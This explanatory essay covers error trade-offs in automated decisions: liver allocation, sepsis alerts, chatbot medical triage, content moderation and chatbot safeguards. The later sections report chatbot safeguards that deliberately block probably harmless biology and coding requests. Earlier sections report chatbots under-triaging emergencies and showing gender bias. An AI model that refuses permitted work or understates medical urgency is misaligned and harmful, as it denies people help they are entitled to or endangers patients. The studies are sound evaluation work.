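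For most of the remaining livers, the software then chooses at random between two groups of patients. There is a 90% chance that it offers the liver to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, in order of their scores, and a 10% chance that it offers it to people with "variant syndromes", in order of waiting time. Variant syndromes are conditions that can justify a transplant even when the usual measures of urgency are low. The percentages match each group's share of new patients. Because of this lottery, the scheme doesn't have to compare, say, years of unbearable itching with a risk of death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that the lottery has worked as intended, with 491 of the 4,910 livers that reached this stage (10%) going to the smaller group's list.

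The review reports mixed results for the scheme. Before 2018, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic makes it harder to compare the scheme with the old one.

### Why younger patients may lose out

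Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled the score and found it tended to favour older patients with chronic liver disease over younger ones (*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, 2024). Narayanan, Wang and colleagues criticise the five-year limit in particular (*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, 2024). The limit removes nearly all of Cara's advantage, because most of her extra years would come after it.

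The score's defenders can reply that Bill can't wait for the next liver, while Cara will probably still be alive when it arrives. That is a good reply for a single liver, but the score ranks patients again for each one, and there may always be another patient who can't wait. Cara could be passed over 20 times in a row, each time for a sensible reason, while her condition gets worse.

The limit also can't be the whole explanation. If Cara became so ill that she would live only three months without a transplant, she would gain about 4.5 of the next five years and easily beat Bill. A young patient that ill would keep losing only if the formula overestimated how long she would survive without a transplant. This could happen if it treated youth as protective even in patients close to death.

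There is some evidence that younger adults do gain less over a limited period. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not.

| Age | Years alive with transplant | Years alive without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
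| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

The youngest group gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because younger patients lived longer without a transplant. But these figures cover only a limited number of years, so they leave out the decades that some of the youngest patients had ahead of them.

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score twice since it began. Its statisticians re-estimated the formula in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in its advisory committees, it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, although this was a statistically significant predictor. The version that took effect in October 2025 still includes age.

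The ninety-month review found that the ages of people joining the list have not changed significantly since the year before the scheme, but the ages of people who receive livers under it have, so the critics have reason to keep asking about age. The statistical test doesn't show which ages gained, and surgeons' decisions to decline livers also affect who receives one. Answering the critics fairly would require comparing patients of different ages who were equally likely to die without a transplant.

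A dispute over donor hearts has moved faster. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and that doctors and families objected because children were waiting five times longer. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced it would give children much higher priority for these hearts from the following week. The change does not increase the supply of hearts, so some adults will wait longer.

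### The sickest, the most lives or the most years

Many countries give livers to the sickest patients first. They use the MELD score, which estimates from blood tests how likely someone is to die within about three months without a transplant. The best argument for this rule is that the sickest patient has no later chance. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* describes the usual objection that, without an upper limit on severity, some livers will go to people too ill to survive long after the operation. Ann would get the liver under this rule, and Bill might die waiting for another.

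The opposite rule gives the liver to whoever would live longest with it. It wastes fewer organs, but it may help people who were in little danger. The UK used a simulation to compare both rules with ranking patients by transplant benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

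The same article explains that the UK judges its scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list, rather than from the day of the transplant. If centres were judged only on how patients fared after a transplant, they could improve their figures by leaving the sickest people on the list, where their deaths would not count.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers extending this approach with forecasts of how patients will behave, which might increase the benefit from each liver. A patient could then be denied a liver because people with a similar history had started drinking again. This differs from holding people responsible for their own choices, because the patient has not yet done anything wrong and may never do so.

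During the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals prepared scores for rationing ventilators. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (White and Lo, 2020) gave each patient 1 to 4 points according to how badly their organs were failing, which was meant to save the most lives. It added 2 or 4 points if they had other illnesses that would shorten their lives, which was meant to save the most years of life. Patients with the lowest totals had priority, and ties went to the younger patient.

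The two aims can conflict. A patient with 2 points for organ failure and no other illness would get a ventilator before a patient with 1 point for organ failure and 2 for heart disease, whose total is 3, despite being less likely to leave hospital alive. Disability advocates objected to this kind of scoring because many disabled people have conditions that shorten life. The points for immediate survival could also be unfair. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana et al., 2021) found that a standard organ-failure score overestimated how many Black patients would die. Hospitals that relied on it would have wrongly given some Black patients lower priority.

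### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a badly chosen prediction. American hospitals used software to choose patients for a programme offering extra nurses and appointments. The hospitals wanted to help the sickest people, but the software predicted how much each person's care would cost.

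Cost is a convenient but flawed measure of illness. Insurers record it, and sick people generally cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other will cost $8,200 because they received too little care in the past. If the programme admits anyone above $9,000, it will turn away the second patient even if the software predicts both costs perfectly.

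At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because places were limited, healthier white patients had been getting help at the expense of sicker Black patients. This happened even though the formula did not use race, and an audit that checked only whether the cost predictions were accurate would have missed it.

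The researchers worked with the software's manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The US transplant network has since corrected a ranking that did use race. A common formula had rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same test result, which could delay their entry to the transplant queue. The network banned the use of race-based formulas in 2022, and in 2023 it began giving affected patients credit for the waiting time they had lost.

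Such problems may be harder to trace when hospitals use a language model to rank patients, because the model has no stated target like cost. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on the five-level scale that many emergency departments use. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, put only 1.6% of patients in the most urgent level, although 16.8% belonged there. It put 78% of the patients who needed immediate resuscitation one level too low, which in a busy department could leave them queuing with people who can safely wait several minutes.

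The researchers also changed each patient's gender while keeping the rest of the record the same. DeepSeek-V3.1's rating changed 12% of the time, and when it did, the woman got the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. At least one other model gave men the less urgent rating slightly more often. A hospital could therefore shift risk between men and women just by switching suppliers.

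### When an alarm should sound

Unlike a ranking, which always puts one patient first, an alarm can sound for every patient or for none. The alarm threshold should depend on how likely a patient is to be ill and how bad a missed illness or a false alarm would be.

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). If the alarm sounds, the patient turns out to be well with a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. It should sound when silence would cost more:

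p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Of 20 patients at that risk, on average one is ill and 19 are well, so the harm of 19 false alarms equals the harm of the one miss avoided. The rule only works if the probabilities are right. If patients shown as having a 5% risk really have a 2% risk, the alarm will sound far too often.

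A hospital usually has to choose between a few alarm settings. In this example, 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. The last two rows show total harm, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 45 | 30 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 190 | 38 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 19% | 44% |
| Total harm if a miss is 5 times as bad | 215 | 138 |
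| Total harm if a miss is 19 times as bad | 285 | 418 |

The low threshold finds 15 more ill patients and causes 152 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

These errors harm different people. A missed patient gets treatment late, and may die. A patient who sets off a false alarm may have needless blood tests, or antibiotics with unpleasant side effects. Other patients wait while staff respond, and they are easy to overlook because the alarm wasn't about them. If every false alarm takes a nurse 15 minutes, the low threshold takes up about 48 hours of nursing time and the high one about 10.

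Counting the harm to other patients can reverse the decision. If the delay caused by a false alarm harms them as much as the alarm harms the person it concerns, each false alarm does twice as much harm. If a miss is still 19 times as bad as the harm to the wrongly alarmed patient alone, the total harm is 475 at the low threshold and 456 at the high one, so the high threshold is now slightly better.

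Staff may also start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. If they ignored a third of the alarms at the low threshold, they would find 30 of the 50 ill patients, the same number as at the high threshold, but with five times as many false alarms.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a natural case for a low alarm threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis.

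The first version did badly in an independent test at the University of Michigan in 2021. It flagged nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to examine eight people to find one case. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

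Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check a lot of patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital would do first, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The point about the threshold is fair for false alarms, but it makes the misses look worse, because the model missed two-thirds of the cases even at that low threshold. With a higher threshold, it would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more cases.

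Epic released a second version in 2022, which learns from each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. Given a random pair of patients, one who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the new model scored the first higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system. That is good, but it still produced a great many alerts, most of them false.

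The false alarm rate depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of the patients whom the new version flagged developed sepsis. But the model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and only about 4% of the alerts were right when each was judged separately. By the threshold rule, responding to every alert is worthwhile on average if a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm, while responding once per patient is worthwhile if a miss is at least six times as bad. A hospital could therefore reduce the burden on everyone else by silencing repeat alerts, without changing the model, though it might then overlook a patient who got worse later.

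Epic still defends the model. In 2026 it told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that a critical review had mostly covered its first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current one across four health systems. That validation appears to be the four-system study that found so many false alerts. Epic also said it advises hospitals to test and adjust the model locally, which the researchers recommend too.

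An inaccurate alarm can still save lives if it gets treatment to people sooner, and there is evidence that sepsis alerts in general do this. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. But hospitals that install an alert often improve their care in other ways at the same time. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients in NHS hospital groups to allow for this. Deaths fell in every group after it introduced its screening tool, but once the researchers accounted for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two groups out of three.

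Randomised trials deal with this problem better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. In a Thai trial, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. These gains are worthwhile, but both trials reported on patients who had sepsis, so they can't show whether the alerts made someone with a broken hip wait longer.

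### Chatbots that advise people when to seek care

A nurse can overrule a sepsis alert, but a chatbot's advice goes straight to a person at home, with no clinician to check it. If the chatbot recommends less urgent care than the person needs (under-triage), that person bears most of the risk. If it recommends more urgent care than needed (over-triage), the person loses time and money, and other patients wait longer in a fuller emergency department.

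OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported how it handled 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

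The chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%). It also told people to see a doctor in 64.8% of the responses where staying at home would have been fine. Both errors can occur together because a four-level scale has three thresholds, which can be wrong in different directions. None of the people who could have stayed at home were sent to an emergency department, so OpenAI could make the chatbot quicker to recommend one without affecting them. The extra emergency visits would come mainly from people who could have waited a day or two.

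The 51.6% figure comes from 64 responses to only four cases, which covered two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17%.

In another case, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions without blood results, but in none of the 16 with normal blood results. Blood tests don't show whether someone is suicidal, so no view about how bad misses are compared with false alarms could justify the difference.

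OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how people normally talk to ChatGPT about their health and was misleading about how ChatGPT performs in real life. It also told Gizmodo that safety improvements were still on the way.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to OpenAI's first point. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not ChatGPT Health itself, on the original versions of the same 60 cases. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate depended heavily on how the models had to answer.

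| How the researchers asked | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| A patient's wording, with a free answer | 50% |
| A patient's wording, with a choice of four letters | 21% |

Every free-form answer that counted as under-triage advised same-day care. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scorers classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, and disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma case clearly required an emergency visit. This was one doctor and a small sample, but it suggests that some of the apparent errors were disagreements between doctors.

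Conditional advice leaves more of the work to the patient, who has to take the measurement, understand it and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage this. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine a medical scenario and choose between five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

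On their own, the models chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using them did so no more than 44% of the time, which was no better than people without them. Both groups of people tended to underestimate the urgency. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

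So OpenAI is right that a written test can misrepresent a real conversation, but a real conversation may well be less safe. The three models were already old when the study came out, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, found much lower error rates. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them about high-risk cases.

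| Model | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

The model with the fewest misses also had the fewest false alarms, so a company with a weaker model can't defend its misses as necessary for sending fewer people to hospital.

Chatbots don't seem to be less confident when they are wrong, so their confidence ratings may not help people decide when to ask someone else. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence and found high confidence in all 23 emergencies the chatbots missed.

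Chatbots might still improve on what people use now. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the NHS's online symptom checker sent four of five emergency cases to hospital and referred the fifth, a sudden eye condition that can cause blindness, to a nurse by phone. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to hospital, but they also overstated the urgency of a kidney infection that the NHS checker rated correctly. Cheng (2026), for the medical website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which a dedicated AI symptom checker left patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of health services. If that result holds elsewhere, such a tool could also shorten waits for people who don't use it.

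## Content moderation and chatbot safeguards: wrongful blocks and missed harm

A medical chatbot's mistakes mainly harm the person using it, but the mistakes of a social network's filter affect more people. Removing a lawful post is a loss for its readers as well as its author. A missed threat can harm its target, others who see it, and sometimes people who have never used the network, such as pupils at a school that somebody plans to attack.

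Platforms enforce their own rules, which forbid much that the law allows, so "lawful" here means that a post breaks none of those rules. A classifier, software trained on labelled examples, scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. The platform typically removes posts above a high threshold automatically, sends those with middling scores to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. People can usually appeal the removal of their posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allows appeals unless there are extreme safety concerns, and also restores posts when it discovers a mistake itself.

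Appeals correct wrongful removals, but often too late. A post about tonight's protest is of little use if it is restored next week. People threatened by a post can report it, but only if they know it exists.

### One million posts

Suppose users write a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful posts. At a high threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%. In the last column, the platform automatically removes posts that score above the high threshold, and reviewers who are right 95% of the time check the 9,790 posts between the two thresholds.

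| | Low threshold | High threshold | High threshold plus human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 900 | 600 | 885 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 400 | 115 |
| Lawful posts removed | 9,990 | about 500 | about 975 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 8% | 55% | 48% |

At the low threshold, 11 out of 12 removals are wrong even with a 1% error rate, because there are 999 lawful posts for every violation. If a third of the 9,990 people whose lawful posts were removed appealed and every appeal succeeded, 6,660 lawful posts would still stay down.

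Under the rule for setting a medical alarm, the low threshold is better than the high one only if a missed violation is more than about 32 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Missing a serious death threat seems to be that much worse, but missing an advertisement for fake sunglasses does not, so a platform should not use the same threshold for every content rule.

Human review catches nearly as many violations as the low threshold, with about a tenth of the wrongful removals. But at 30 seconds per reviewed post, it takes about 82 hours for every million posts, and Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items every three months.

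### Choosing which errors to make

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks debates about moderation should start from numbers like these. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she describes how platforms moved away from "posts-as-trumps", her term for treating each post as a matter of individual right. They now write rules that balance speech against other interests, knowing that enforcement will sometimes fail. She argues that moderation on this scale will always involve error, so the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer.

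Douek told Tech Policy Press that her work on the subject came partly from frustration with endless stories about whether a platform should have left up a particular post. She accepts that such decisions matter. But someone who investigated one of the 9,990 wrongful removals would see an isolated mistake, and restoring that post after an outcry would not change the error rate.

The opposing view is that each speaker has a claim to a correct decision. A woman whose post broke no rule has done nothing to lose that claim, and the platform can't justify removing her post by pointing out that its decisions are reasonably accurate on average. Taken literally, though, this claim would forbid all moderation, since the only way to never remove a post that broke no rule is to remove nothing, and people who receive threats also have claims on the platform.

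A weaker version is more plausible. Courts know that they will convict some innocent people, and we still let them hold trials, but we insist that each defendant get a fair hearing. Similarly, a speaker could claim a right to a low risk of wrongful removal, an explanation, and an appeal to someone who reads the post. This is compatible with Douek's argument. In a later article, Douek set "systems thinking" against a standard picture preoccupied with individual decisions. Klonick (2023) objects in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that this makes the future of online speech look like an either-or choice. She seems right that a platform can both publish its error rates and hear appeals, although both cost money that it could spend on a better classifier.

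An individual's claim against moderation errors is strongest when the errors keep affecting the same people. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued that people have no complaint about a policy that lowered their risk in advance, even if it later harms them. Most users are both speakers and possible targets, so it may be fair for them to accept a moderate number of wrongful removals in exchange for protection from threats. But a user whose ordinary way of writing sets off the filter suffers far more wrongful removals than others for the same protection.

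Choosing between wrongful blocks and missed harm also requires knowing how many of each there are. Outsiders mostly depend on platforms for those figures, though European law now requires independent audits of the largest platforms.

### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta changed its content moderation to reduce wrongful removals. It kept searching automatically for illegal and very harmful material, but relied more on users' reports for less serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off systems that were making too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. In December 2024, it had been removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

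Meta acknowledged that it would miss more harmful posts in order to wrongly remove fewer harmless ones. It still automatically hides bullying and some other harmful posts from teenagers, so it accepted more risk for adult users than for young ones.

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it put the reduction at more than 75%. It first published worldwide figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The table shows the mistakes alongside Meta's estimates of how often people see violent and graphic content on Facebook. "Prevalence" is the share of all views that are of violating content.

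| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | just under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | similar, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20–0.21% |

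Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) provides the figures for the end of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) provides the latest figures and also puts wrongful removals on Instagram at about 8%.

Violent content on Facebook roughly tripled by Meta's measure, but the new thresholds probably explain only part of the increase. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. It attributed the rise in late 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples, and the 2026 rise to "real world events". Bullying on Facebook rose much less, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. Even that increase would mean about a million more views of bullying for every ten billion views.

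The fall in mistakes is also hard to interpret because, as Social Media Today points out, a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment is no better. If Meta made 15 mistakes in 100 removals and then seven or eight in 50, it would have halved its mistakes without becoming more accurate. Meta did report removing less content in a range of areas. The worldwide figures are better evidence because they measure mistakes as a share of removals, but they suggest a smaller improvement than the American figures.

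Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates the share of its removals that were correct by having people check samples of them. The measure leaves out everything Meta missed, so a platform that removed only one post all year would have a perfect score if that removal was correct.

Prevalence is also an incomplete measure of harm because it counts views. A video of a killing that a million people watch counts a million times, while a threat that only its target reads counts once. Prevalence also depends on the platform's rules. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time. Insults that the new rules allow no longer count, although their targets still see them.

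Critics attacked the change from both sides. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. Meta's figures don't suggest a drop that large, though they can't rule out serious harm to particular groups. When the first results came out, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of presenting them as a victory.

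Free-speech groups were more welcoming, with reservations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had admitted its automated systems made mistakes, which reportedly included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). But it condemned the new rules for selectively allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people, who could then suffer from both wrongful blocks and missed harm. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, welcomed Meta's recognition of the problem but was unsure that the plans would work. It argued that users who feel censored leave for smaller platforms where everyone agrees with them and views become more extreme.

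Platforms can sometimes protect viewers better without wrongly removing more speech. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity that its older systems had missed, and the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The overall share of wrongful removals did not noticeably rise. Meta had already reported that language models were beginning to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas.

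### Dialects and languages

A classifier trained on people's labels also learns their misunderstandings. In 2019, the computer scientist Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on several widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was how people labelled the tweets. They rated fewer African American English tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

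The balance between wrongful blocks and missed harm can also differ by language. After fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which found in 2022 that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. As a result, Arabic speakers more often lost lawful posts, and people targeted by hostile posts in Hebrew had less protection.

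The worst known failure to protect people was in Myanmar, where incitement on Facebook put even people without accounts at risk. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, when hatred of the Rohingya minority was already spreading there. In 2018, after the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

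These findings predate the language models that platforms now use, which handle many more languages. It is hard to tell how much has changed, because Meta samples posts in multiple languages but publishes one worldwide figure. If 95% of removals were in languages where Meta was right 92% of the time, and the other 5% in languages where it was right 72% of the time, the worldwide figure would still be 91%.

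Raising the threshold for a dialect that the classifier misreads would spare its speakers some wrongful removals. But people often threaten others in their own community, so some of the extra missed threats would target speakers of the same dialect. Better training examples could reduce both errors. Nobody can discover a disparity between dialects by arguing about one post, which is one of the best reasons to adopt Douek's approach.

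### Chatbots that hold back

Chatbot safeguards involve a similar trade-off, but wrongful refusals and missed harm may affect different people. A student loses an answer when a chatbot wrongly refuses to explain how a virus spreads, but if it helps someone make a weapon, the victims will mostly be people who took no part in the conversation.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers these requests instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to divert, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist would have lost the better model far more often than a novelist.

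Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an intentional "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Before relaunching the model on 1 July, it also added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

The threshold rule explains why a company might do this. If helping someone build a biological weapon is a million times as bad as wrongly diverting a student, the company should divert any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of coming from an attacker. It can rarely be sure enough that a question about viruses falls below that threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could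 be catastrophic. The company added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported that it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests but did not report what share of them it misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benefit to users came with more danger to other people.

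Both strict and loose safeguards can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. If a drug developer gets worse help, for example, patients may wait longer for a treatment. To address this, Anthropic verifies professionals and gives them looser safeguards. This is better than one threshold for everyone, although it will probably help researchers at established institutions sooner than students or independent scientists.

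Getting a weaker model's answer is a much smaller harm than losing a post or getting no answer. Users who know they got a weaker model's answer can rephrase or go elsewhere. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gives worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic says the classifiers check every request to the model and that it is trying to make them more precise. It also keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and reduce false positives, so even business customers whose requests are never flagged give up some privacy.

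### Guessing a user's age

Some safeguards depend on who the user is, which the company may not know. In June 2026 the American government briefly barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. OpenAI has similar difficulty identifying children, so it estimates users' ages.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when during the day it is active and how its use changes over time. If the user seems to be under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that an adult's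 account can later switch to the teenage version if the prediction changes.

OpenAI has published no error rates for its age prediction. Suppose a service has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and its model mistakes 3% of the adults for teenagers and 20% of the teenagers for adults. Three million adults would lose access to some content, and two million teenagers would go without the extra protection. Treating users of uncertain age as teenagers would protect more teenagers but restrict more adults.

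This seems a reasonable default, because an adult can reverse the mistake. But the adult has to send a selfie, or in some cases an official ID, to a verification company called Persona. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version, and that many minded giving up further personal details more than the extra step. A teenager mistaken for an adult has no reason to complain. OpenAI will therefore hear mostly about adults mistaken for teenagers, and if it judged the system by complaints, it would think the opposite error was rare.

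### Reporting a user to the police

Reporting someone to the police, or failing to, can do far more harm than refusing a request. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Standard reports that the attack killed eight people and injured 27, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to act on the account.

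OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In a February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required (O'Leary, 2026). The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT; OpenAI later discovered a second account. Banning someone can stop a company's product from helping them, but it does little to protect the people they may be planning to hurt.

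The company also had a reason for caution. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which is very critical of the decision, notes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The concern is legitimate because attackers are rare. If 100 of 500 million users were planning an attack, a classifier that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 innocent users would still flag about 50,000 innocent people.

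OpenAI therefore has people check what the software finds. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. The company tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and it no longer expects the user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under these looser criteria.

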